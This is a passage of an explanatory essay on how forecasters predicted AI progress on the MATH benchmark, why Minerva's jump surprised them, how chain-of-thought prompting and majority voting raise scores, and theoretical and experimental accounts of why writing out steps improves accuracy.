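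Hypermind's combined point estimate for MATH was 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought a score above 20% in 2022 was extremely unlikely.

Steinhardt thought at the time that these forecasts were bold. The 52% forecast for 2025 surprised him so much that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He wrote that he assumed the forecasters were right but was curious how they got their numbers. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

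Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH came out on the day the first forecasts fell due. It was close to what the forecasters had expected for 2025, about three years later. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, a workshop talk (Steinhardt, 2022), described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted.

The other three forecasts were much closer. The best MMLU score was 67.5% rather than the predicted 57.1%, which was outside the forecasters' 90% range. The result on a video recognition benchmark was slightly higher than forecast, at 75.3% instead of 73.0%, and the result on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate manipulation was lower, at 66.6% instead of 70.4%.

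Majority voting widened the gap between Minerva's score and the forecast, but even with a single answer per problem, Minerva's 33.6% would have been far above what forecasters thought plausible. PaLM's 8.8% would have been below their point estimate. A model could also exceed the forecast without Minerva's mathematical training data: Lewkowycz and colleagues gave the same kind of test to davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, and it scored 19.1% without that data or voting.

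### Were the forecasters just bad at this?

Steinhardt considered several objections to the contest, including that the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, split across four yearly questions and 60 to 70 participants, so an average forecaster could expect about $20 per question. Another objection is that Hypermind's interface sometimes limited how wide a distribution could be, which may have made forecasters look more certain than they were. The forecasters may also have been poorly suited to these questions, since such forecasters mostly work on geopolitics.

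The best reply to the three objections is a separate forecast to which none of them applies. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. The group used a tool that allowed distributions of any shape. Their question was about MATH in 2026, and 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their distribution. They therefore gave only about a one in four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher than the one Minerva reached four years earlier.

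Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part in the Hypermind contest, had also published his predictions. Steinhardt found that Minerva's result was even further outside Lifland's distribution than outside the forecasters' combined distribution. Lifland replied that Steinhardt had reproduced the chart for a different question, but that the correct chart was hardly better. He said a more flexible interface would have made him put more weight on high scores, but he was 90% sure that Minerva's 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

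As Steinhardt remarked, the 2022 forecast would have looked much better if Google had published a day later. I don't think the timing excuses the forecasters, because they also predicted only 21% for June 2023.

It is harder to say whether machine learning researchers would have done better, because they hadn't written down their predictions. Steinhardt guessed that the typical researcher would have done worse, since he had expected slower progress than the forecasters did and believed that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress. His impression of his colleagues' views came from conversations, and Planned Obsolescence found no other advance predictions to test it against.

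### A forecast for June 2023, method by method

Steinhardt had urged other researchers to commit themselves to numbers, so in July 2022 he made his own forecast for the following June. He and his research group spent an hour on it. They listed the ways in which somebody might improve on Minerva and estimated what each was worth:

| Possible improvement | Estimated gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
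| A better way than majority voting to choose among samples | 8 is easy to imagine, up to 25 |
| Fine-tuning on more mathematical data | About 5 |
| A better-trained version of PaLM | About 4 |
| Better chain-of-thought prompting | 3 to 5, possibly 10 |
| A larger model | A couple |

The 25 points in the first row come from the hand check of pass@256. If the 62-billion-weight model could really solve 68% of the problems and majority voting solved 43.4%, a perfect selector would add about 25 points.

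Steinhardt didn't simply add up the rows, because some of these things might not happen. He expected a gain of about 21 points, to 71%, if a large organisation tried to improve on Minerva. He also extrapolated from past progress. The best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and at that rate it would have reached 85%. But new benchmarks often see one huge improvement followed by slower ones, so he assumed 60% of the old pace and again got 71%. He allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress.

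Steinhardt then looked at the forecasting website Metaculus, which had opened its own question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), a few days after Minerva appeared. Its users' median forecast was 74%. He raised his own median from 71% to 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%. Hypermind's median at the time was 64.1%.

### How the 2023 forecasts turned out

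The score for June 2023 was 69.6%, reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who had fine-tuned GPT-4. Steinhardt reviewed the forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, so he had slightly overestimated progress. Metaculus had overestimated it slightly more.

On MATH alone, Steinhardt judged Hypermind's forecast the best of the three, because its distribution was narrower and still included the result. But Hypermind did badly on MMLU, where its median forecast in July had been 72.5% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. That score fell at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast. Over both benchmarks, he ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself and Hypermind last. He acknowledged that two questions are a short track record. His forecast was also not independent of Metaculus's, since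 he had moved it towards theirs.

A separate tournament in 2022 asked superforecasters (people with strong general forecasting records) and AI experts to predict scores on MATH in 2024. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile was 55%, less than five points above a score Minerva reached at about that time. Steinhardt thought they had not foreseen Minerva, or perhaps hadn't had time to take it into account. The experts' final median was 80%, and Steinhardt rated them above the superforecasters.

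Some later forecasts were very accurate. For FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% and a result of 40.7%. On MATH itself, models soon had little room left to improve. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) reports a top score of 96.4% on a 500-problem version, and the company no longer tests new models on it.

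Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he divides the rise since Minerva as follows (he counts 18 points, although the difference between 50.3% and 69.6% is 19.3):

| Source of the rise | Points |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions with correct answers | +8 |
| A bigger model | +5 |
| A better balance between model size and training text | +4 |
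| More training data | +2 |
| Less fine-tuning on mathematical text | −1 |

These are guesses, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training data. The first row is the most uncertain. Lightman and colleagues had the model write solutions to training problems, kept those with correct final answers, and fine-tuned it on them. They did this only to make the model put each step on its own line, but Steinhardt suspected that it also made the model more accurate, since Huang and colleagues had raised a GSM8K score from 74% to 82% with a similar technique in 2022.

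Every row in Steinhardt's table is a change in training. He was about right on the size of the gain from better chains of thought, but he had mostly expected it to come from better ways to use a finished model. The one large improvement in choosing among samples came in the same OpenAI paper, where a trained verifier beat majority voting by about 10 points, within the range he had predicted. The score didn't count because the researchers had trained on data that the contest's rules excluded.

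## Why the gains from prompting and voting were hard to predict

Forecasters in 2021 gave almost no probability to a score like Minerva's. Published trends in model size made high scores look unattainable, and trials on small models suggested that writing out steps made answers worse. Voting helped little until models wrote out their steps. But much of what went into Minerva had already been published when the forecasts closed, so a careful forecaster could have allowed for a large jump, even without knowing when it would come.

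### Two extrapolations from 2021

In March 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a language model would need about 10³⁵ weights to score 40% on MATH, compared with about 10¹¹ in GPT-3. They assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points.

In March 2021, "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to reach 40% accuracy on the dataset if the scaling trend continued. The paper's GPT-2 scores give the same result. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion weights raised accuracy from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, another 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases. Fifteen months later, the Minerva model with 62 billion weights scored 43.4% with majority voting.

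The trend came from GPT-2 models that differed in almost nothing but size. All had trained on the same mathematical exercises, and each gave one direct answer per problem. Extending the trend line to 540 billion weights gives a score of about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8%. The comparison is rough, because PaLM wrote out its steps and had no fine-tuning on MATH. Still, the line doesn't seem a bad guide to the effect of size alone, though it predicted the best score poorly because researchers changed more than size. Hendrycks and colleagues offered their own extrapolation as a reason to look for new algorithms, not as a forecast.

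"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" also gave evidence of how much a change in training could matter. Before GPT-2 was fine-tuned on MATH, it was trained on 23 gigabytes of exercises, some from Khan Academy and most generated by computer scripts. A model with 0.1 billion weights scored 5.4% with this training, while a GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights scored 5.2% without it. The exercises therefore had about the same effect as a 130-fold increase in size.

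A straight line is also a questionable choice for scores this close to zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use an S-curve instead:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply the score rises. As C increases, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. If capability grows by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size, an S-curve through the same two GPT-2 scores reaches 40% at about 10¹⁹ weights. Changing the shape of the curve divides the estimate by 10¹⁶, but the size is still impractical and neither estimate is very reliable.

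In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues similarly projected that a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ weights to solve 80% of the problems in GSM8K. To reach the same score, the GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights would probably need at least a hundred times as much training data, or 750,000 problems. They were less sure of the second estimate because accuracy did not seem to follow a log-linear trend in the amount of data.

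The old MATH trend came from direct answers, but the models behind the GSM8K trend already wrote out full solutions and had a calculator. The GSM8K trend instead held fixed the fine-tuning method and the use of one solution per problem. Huang and colleagues changed both in 2022 and reached 82% with PaLM, which has roughly one twenty-thousandth of the projected number of weights.

Fine-tuned GPT-3 models had scored 20.6% with 6 billion weights and 33% with 175 billion. Extending that trend would put a model of PaLM's size at about 37%, but PaLM scored 56.9% with eight worked examples in its prompt, even with only one solution per problem. Some of the difference probably comes from training, since PaLM had processed 780 billion tokens and GPT-3 only 300 billion.

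### Small models gave the wrong answer

Researchers usually try an idea on a small model first, because large ones are expensive. For chain-of-thought prompting, tests on small models were misleading, since all seven models with fewer than 10 billion weights in the original experiments did worse when they wrote out reasoning steps than when they answered directly.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases of this kind. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They also call a technique emergent if it has no benefit, or does harm, until models reach a certain size. The table gives the smallest scale at which they found a benefit. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

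| Technique | Model | Weights (billions) | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad for eight-digit addition, with fine-tuning | LaMDA | 0.04 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, word problems | LaMDA | 68 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Majority voting | LaMDA | 68 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, StrategyQA | PaLM | 62 | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| "Let's think step by step" | GPT-3 | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

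The thresholds depend on which model sizes the experimenters had, and Wei, Tay and colleagues point out that better training data can lower them. Still, the thresholds explain why a trial of prompting on a small model would have failed. The scratchpad worked in a tiny model because Nye and colleagues had fine-tuned it for one narrow task. Prompting alone needed a model trained with over a thousand times as much compute.

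A negative result can mislead even when the model is large. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later did better than guessing with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the training compute.

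The failure of small models to benefit from worked steps explains only why people without access to a large model didn't foresee the gains. GPT-3 was large enough to benefit on word problems, and outside users could run it from 2020. They could have measured its large gain on MultiArith directly, without extrapolating from smaller models.

### Would a finer measure have given a warning?

Some researchers think that emergent abilities only look sudden because of how people score them. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo observe that a model's average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as the model grows, so the probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly too. But an answer of L tokens counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the probability of this is about p to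 the power L.

The table works this out for answers of five tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Accuracy on the whole answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 97% | 86% | 0.15 |

From the first row to the second, the average number of wrong tokens falls by 1, and accuracy rises by 14 percentage points. From the second to the third, that average again falls by 1, but accuracy rises by 42 points. On a test with few questions, the model in the first row could easily score zero.

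Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump as the models got larger when they marked each answer right or wrong, but the improvement was smooth when they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

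The same argument applies to written solutions. If a problem takes five steps and one wrong step ruins the answer, final accuracy can stay near zero while the individual steps get steadily better. A researcher who had graded each step of small models' solutions might have seen progress that did not show up in the final scores.

Wei, Tay and colleagues had considered this explanation and found it incomplete. It doesn't explain why the steps themselves become better than random, and jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reply that marking a single choice right or wrong is also all-or-nothing. LaMDA's jumps on such tasks disappeared when they scored the model by the probability it gave to the right option. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei, Tay and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer was already rising in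 models whose accuracy was still near chance. But this didn't tell them at what model size accuracy would start to rise, which is the main difficulty for forecasters.

Later work suggests that some thresholds are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next token. Models with the same loss did about equally well on other tasks, whatever their size, as long as they shared the same training text and design. On certain tasks, performance improved markedly only when the loss fell below a particular value, even when performance was scored with continuous measures. A trend fitted only to models with higher losses would have missed the ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo do not rule out such thresholds, and say only that some of the reported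 jumps are artefacts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who don't consider these abilities truly emergent. They attribute the abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is a model's use of the examples in its prompt. On that view, a model's score depends heavily on what the tester puts in the prompt.

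The dispute over scoring has limited bearing on chain-of-thought prompting. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo scored the same outputs in different ways, but a new prompt produces different outputs. Scoring direct answers more finely can't show what the model would have written if asked for steps. Someone had to try the method before a better measure could help anyone extrapolate from the results.

### Voting was worth little until models wrote out their steps

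Majority voting added 18 percentage points to PaLM's GSM8K score when the model wrote out its steps, but a forecaster who had tested voting on direct answers would have seen almost no benefit. On MATH, voting also helped the larger Minerva models more than the smallest one.

Adding up the gains measured separately in 2021 would therefore have underestimated the combined gain. This can't fully explain the failed forecast, though, because Minerva scored 33.6% without voting, which was also far above the forecast.

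Combined methods also don't always do better than the sum of their parts. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, suspect that returns diminish when several methods improve the same task, though they found few studies that report results for methods both separately and together. Larger combined gains and diminishing returns are both plausible at different stages. Written steps made voting useful, but two ways of choosing among the same solutions will often fix the same mistakes.

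### A trend can't date a new method

The best published score on MATH stayed at 6.9% for more than a year and then rose by 43 points in a day. No smooth curve fitted to the earlier scores would have predicted that jump, and extending a line through both scores to June 2023 gave a forecast about 15 points too high.

A forecaster who expects a jump in scores can still reasonably give a low central forecast if the jump will probably come after the deadline. Suppose a forecaster sees a 25% chance that a new method will raise the score to 45% before the deadline, and otherwise expects 10%. The median forecast is 10%, but a quarter of the probability is still on 45%. The forecasters of 2021 put almost no probability on scores above 20%. Uncertainty about the date could justify their point estimate of 12.7%, but not such a narrow range.

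The rate of past breakthroughs gives some guidance, even if nobody can predict when a particular one will come. In his July 2022 forecast, Steinhardt counted six language models since the beginning of 2019 that had set records on a broad range of tasks, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e⁻¹·⁷, or 18%. He guessed that major papers on mathematics in particular come out at a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of a year without any. He thought the two were probably correlated, and so arrived at his 12% chance of no significant progress.

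### What was already in print by September 2021

The forecasting contest stayed open until the end of September 2021. By then GPT-3 users had shared step-by-step dialogues, Reynolds and McDonell had proposed adding a sentence to the prompt that asks for steps, and Hendrycks and colleagues had measured a large benefit from mathematical training. Forecasters therefore had access to the two main methods behind Minerva's 33.6% score, extra mathematical training and written steps.

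Forecasters could also have looked at other benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. A first score often comes from a few quick attempts by the people who made the benchmark, so it is weak evidence of what a determined team could achieve. Researchers had tested only a few kinds of model on MATH by 2021.

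Steinhardt's method-by-method forecast for 2023, which came within four points of the result, is further evidence that such progress is predictable.

But he had an easier task than the forecasters of 2021. By July 2022, the Minerva paper had measured the effects of extra training and voting on MATH itself, and had estimated how much a better way of choosing among samples could add. In September 2021, no one had published accuracy figures for prompting a large model to write steps. The GSM8K paper came out that October, the scratchpad paper in November, and the self-consistency paper the following March. Anyone forecasting method by method in 2021 would have had to guess how much each promising idea would help.

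The forecasters should therefore have allowed for a serious chance of a score above 30%, though the evidence at the time did not justify a central forecast anywhere near 50%. They could have known that several easy improvements were untested, but not how much those improvements would help.

### Pricing a method in training compute

It is hard to compare a gain of 10 points on one benchmark with a gain of 10 points on another. Davidson and colleagues convert both into training compute. They define the compute-equivalent gain of a method in four steps:

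1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C, and measure its score without the method.
2. Measure the score of an equally trained model with the method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach this second score without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the method improves a benchmark score as much as five times the training compute would. The gain for chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K comes from comparing two PaLM models. The model with 62 billion weights scored 29.9% when it wrote out its steps, and the model with 540 billion scored 17.9% when it answered directly. Both had trained on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their number of weights. The smaller model therefore beat one trained with about 9 times as much compute (540/62).

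Since the smaller model won by 12 points, the true figure for this pair should be higher than 9, but there was no larger PaLM to compare the smaller model with. Davidson and colleagues often report lower bounds like this because they relied on published scores instead of running their own experiments.

| Method and test | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps, GSM8K | about 9 | up to 10 times as much |
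| Written steps, joining last letters | more than 67 | up to 10 times as much |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions, GSM8K | more than 26 | about 200 times as much |
| Minerva's extra training, GSM8K | 5 | unchanged |
| Minerva's extra training and voting, GSM8K | 6 | more than 16 times as much |
| Minerva's extra training, MATH | 1,700 | unchanged |
| Minerva's extra training and voting, MATH | 1,200,000 | more than 64 times as much |

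They give no separate figure for voting. Dividing the last row by the one before it suggests that voting was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 700 on MATH but by only 1.2 on GSM8K.

The enormous figures for MATH reflect PaLM's slow improvement with scale more than the benefit of voting. PaLM's score rose only from 1.5% with 8 billion weights to 8.8% with 540 billion, or about 4 points per tenfold increase in compute. The smallest Minerva scored 25.4% with voting, 24 points above the PaLM model of the same size. At that rate, a 24-point gain would take six tenfold increases in compute, or a factor of about a million. The same arithmetic produced the figure of 10³⁵ weights in 2021, and it is no more reliable here. Davidson and colleagues themselves call some of these estimates implausibly high.

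The figure of 9 for written steps is also uncertain. The largest PaLM had seen too little text for its size, so a better-trained model with the same compute would have been harder to beat. Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate from models with 52 and 175 billion weights that were probably better trained. On seven tests, mostly of language and general knowledge, the gain was only between 1.2 and 2. On AQuA, the one mathematical test, the estimate was 0.05, but this figure is meaningless because, without written steps, the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Written steps raised the larger model's AQuA score by more than 10 points.

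Selective reporting probably inflates the estimates too. Researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their method does best, and are more likely to compare it with a larger model when the comparison is flattering. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates together show a typical gain of more than 5. That seems fair for mathematics, but their second estimate suggests that prompting helps much less in other subjects.

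More recent estimates measure something broader. Ho and colleagues fitted their S-curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which gives each model a single capability number. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. That gain combines the effects of everything that raised scores, including more training compute, better training and longer reasoning before the answer. Some entries are models with a specific limit on reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that ran different models in different ways. The scale can therefore track overall progress, but it can't isolate the gains from prompting or voting.

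### A test result is a lower bound

A test of a finished model shows what the model can do with the methods the tester used. If someone finds a better method later, the same weights will score higher. Testing the original GPT-3 on MultiArith in 2020 with only final answers in the prompt would have underestimated it by a factor of five. Lucky guesses or memorised answers can also make a benchmark score too high, but a better prompt can only reveal more of what a model can do.

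This matters most when developers test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as by making weapons. Davidson and colleagues recommend that testers use the best available prompts, tools and selection methods, and still treat the result as a lower bound. They also recommend a safety buffer, so that protective measures such as restricted access take effect before the model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

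Anthropic's 2023 safety policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of its attempts, and it treated a warning threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. This low bar makes sense because majority voting and verifiers can turn occasional success into reliable success.

Choosing the size of a buffer is much harder. If a future method improves a model as much as nine times the training compute would, the buffer has to cover that improvement. Estimates for written steps alone range from 1.2 to more than 67 times the training compute, depending on the task. Davidson and colleagues suspect that some methods, including majority voting, are one-time gains that nobody will improve on by much. They expect further progress from prompting, tools and programs that let a model act as an agent.

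A developer who keeps control of a model can manage with a smaller buffer. If users reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can watch for new methods that make it more dangerous and limit or withdraw access.

Rules that apply only to large training runs would not cover these improvements. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few organisations can afford. Prompting requires no training, and even the methods that need fine-tuning typically use less than 1% of the original training compute. Many more people can therefore improve a model than could have trained it, and they may do so in ways its developer never tested.

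## Why writing out steps makes answers more accurate

In 2022 researchers could measure the gain from written steps but did not know its cause. They have since proposed several explanations. Written steps may let a model do more sequential computation, or connect facts that rarely appeared together in its training text. The worked examples in a prompt may mainly show the model what format to use. Extra tokens may also help regardless of their content. Most of these explanations are compatible, and some experiments distinguish between them.

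### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose five cups stand in positions 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup in position 1. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 5 and 2. The ball moves to position 3, then to 5, stays there during the third swap and ends in position 2.

A model that writes out its steps can note the ball's position after each swap: 3, 5, 5, 2. To write each number, it only has to find the previous position and the next swap in the text, so the last number is no harder to work out than the first, however many swaps there are.

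A model that answers directly must combine all the swaps within its layers. A few layers could merge neighbouring swaps in parallel, turning each pair into a single rearrangement and halving the list, and the next few could halve it again. A list of 1,000 swaps takes about 10 such rounds, and a list of a million takes about 20. The model has a fixed number of layers, so this method fails once the list is long enough.

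### What the theorems prove

Researchers turned to circuit complexity to rule out a cleverer method that needs only a fixed number of rounds. This field studies what networks of simple logic gates, called circuits, can compute. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. In the class NC¹, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it does when swaps are merged in pairs.

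Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network with a fixed number of layers. Earlier researchers had proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers directly. Most theorists believe that some problems in NC¹, including the five-cup problem, lie outside TC⁰. If so, no such transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can solve the cup problem directly for lists of every length.

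Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. To keep the numbers small, they used remainders after division by a fixed prime. Under the same assumption about TC⁰, a model with any fixed number of layers that answers directly must fail at some input length, unless its width grows faster than any power of the length.

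They also constructed a transformer that can write out a full solution. For arithmetic, it carries out one operation per line and copies the rest of the expression. This takes only five layers, or four for the equations, and the model doesn't need to be wider for longer problems. Each written result goes back into the input, so the chain of dependent calculations can grow with the length of the text.

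In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the gain depends on how many tokens the model writes. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more than with none |
| About n | Anything that needs one simple update per input symbol, such as the cup problem |
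| About n² | Also whether a network of one-way roads has a route between two points |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer that writes T tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates. The transformer writes each gate's output as one token and looks up earlier outputs when it needs them.

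Their proof also explains why a very short chain of thought adds little. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 have only 1,024 possible sequences. A wide enough network can check all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one, so writing out the tokens doesn't reduce the depth it needs. As the chain gets longer, the number of possible sequences soon becomes too large to check in parallel.

Li and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why rows of dots left accuracy at the baseline in 2022. When a model writes an intermediate result, later passes can use it from their first layer. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result to later passes. The dots let the model do more calculations in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many it can do in sequence when each depends on the one before.

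### Why a proof about transformers may not apply to a trained model

These theorems concern what a model could compute with some choice of weights. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that only the negative results, which show that no weights can solve a problem, carry over directly to training. Training may fail to find suitable weights even when they exist.

The positive results also rely on idealised models. Merrill and Sabharwal let the model average over only the tokens it needs, and they slightly change how each layer rescales its numbers. Li and colleagues allow different weights for each input length, while a real model uses the same weights for all lengths.

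The negative results also have limited relevance to school mathematics, because they guarantee failure only at some input length, which may be very large. A GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps and GPT-3 has 96 layers, so the theorems do not rule out GPT-3 solving such problems directly. Its low scores with direct answers show that its training did not produce weights that do so. Written steps may still have helped because each pass then had to do only a short calculation that the model had already learned.

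### Small transformers trained with and without steps

Feng and colleagues tested whether models learn such solutions in training. They trained small transformers on four tasks, with a million examples of each: arithmetic, linear equations, finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, and computing edit distance, a measure of how much one string must be changed to become another. Three-layer models trained to write out the steps were almost perfect on all four, even on systems of five equations, whose solutions take about 500 tokens. Models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, even with five layers.

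The models trained to write out steps seem to have learned a procedure. One trained on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. Accuracy also stayed above 95% when 30% of the arithmetic solutions in the training data lacked a step and had one wrong token.

As with scratchpads, the gain might come only from the extra information in each training example. Li and colleagues tested this with three kinds of training:

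- In the direct version, the model learned only the final answer.
- In the "hint" version, it also learned to output each intermediate result, but could not read these results afterwards.
- In the chain-of-thought version, each intermediate result became part of the input for the next step.

Models that tracked rearrangements of five objects without writing steps usually scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five positions. Hints always did better than direct training, but chain of thought beat hints on all three tasks that theorists think require sequential work, by the widest margin when the model had few layers. The intermediate results therefore help most when the model can use them as input. Nye and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about scratchpads in 2021, using a less direct test.

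Li and colleagues approximated the accuracy of the chain-of-thought version. They supplied the correct earlier steps and calculated the probability that the model would get every next token right. This slightly understates accuracy, because a model can occasionally reach the right answer through a wrong step, so the approximation doesn't favour their conclusion.

Researchers trained all these models from scratch on a single task, using examples that included correct steps. Prompting a large language model involves no such training. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain how a prompt makes a model write steps, or why larger models benefit more.

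### Connecting facts that seldom occur together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) looked to the training text to explain why writing out steps helps. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Encyclopedia pages about countries name the capital, and pages about cities describe the climate, but a page about France may not describe the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use the connection between Paris and its climate, which it has seen many times.

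The same idea works with probabilities. Let A, B and C be three variables that can each be 0 or 1, where A affects B and B affects C. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

Suppose that when A is 1, B is 1 with 90% probability, and that C is 1 with 90% probability if B is 1 and 20% if B is 0. The probability that C is 1 when A is 1 is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83%. A model that has only seen A with B and B with C has enough information to calculate this, but no examples of A with C to learn from directly.

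Prystawski and colleagues studied a chain of variables in which only neighbours appear together in the training data. They proved that reasoning through the intermediate variables gives a more accurate average estimate than answering directly. The proof assumes an idealised learner with a slight bias towards treating all values as equally likely. When two variables never appear together in training, nothing in the data corrects this bias, so the learner's direct estimate gives every value the same probability.

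Their experiment used more complicated networks. They generated 100, each with 100 variables and random links between them, and selected ten for the experiment. For each of the ten, they trained a small GPT-2-style model on a million samples. Every sample listed the values of a few variables close to one another in the network. The researchers made sure that 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together, and then tested the models on these pairs in four ways:

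| What the model writes before its estimate | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline |
| The variables that link the pair, chosen by the researchers | Ideal steps |
| Variables of its own choice | Steps without guidance |
| The same number of irrelevant variables | Control for the extra text |

Ideal steps and the model's own steps both led to significantly better estimates than answering directly, and the two did about equally well. Both also led to better estimates than steps made of irrelevant variables. The model often chose sensible steps without help. In 70% of its attempts, the variables it wrote accounted for the whole connection between the pair.

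The benefit of writing out steps depended on the training data. When each sample contained nearly all the variables, writing steps gave no substantial improvement. When samples grouped barely related variables, the model did not reliably learn connections that it could combine. For related pairs that had appeared together in ordinary training samples, the model's direct answers were already almost perfect.

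Writing out steps can also make up for missing training data. A model trained on local samples came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens when it wrote out steps. A model that answered directly needed more than three times as much training to do as well, even though its training samples were nearly complete and included the tested pairs.

A single chain of thought can still give an inaccurate answer. In the calculation above, a model that happens to write B = 0 would put the probability of C at 20%, and only an average over many runs comes close to 83%. Prystawski and colleagues averaged ten runs per estimate, which they compare to majority voting, and found large errors with fewer runs.

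It is less clear how much of the gain in mathematics comes from connecting separate facts. The explanation is plausible for arithmetic too, because a text that works out 23 − 20 + 6 in one step is presumably rarer than one that contains 23 − 20 = 3 or 3 + 6 = 9. But the experiment used artificial variables and no worked examples, and the researchers say it applies best to prompts such as "Let's think step by step".

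### Worked examples with invalid steps

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022; not the team that introduced majority voting) tested whether a model learns how to reason from the examples in its prompt. If so, wrong examples should do a lot of harm. They rewrote Wei and colleagues' worked examples so that the steps no longer led to the answer.

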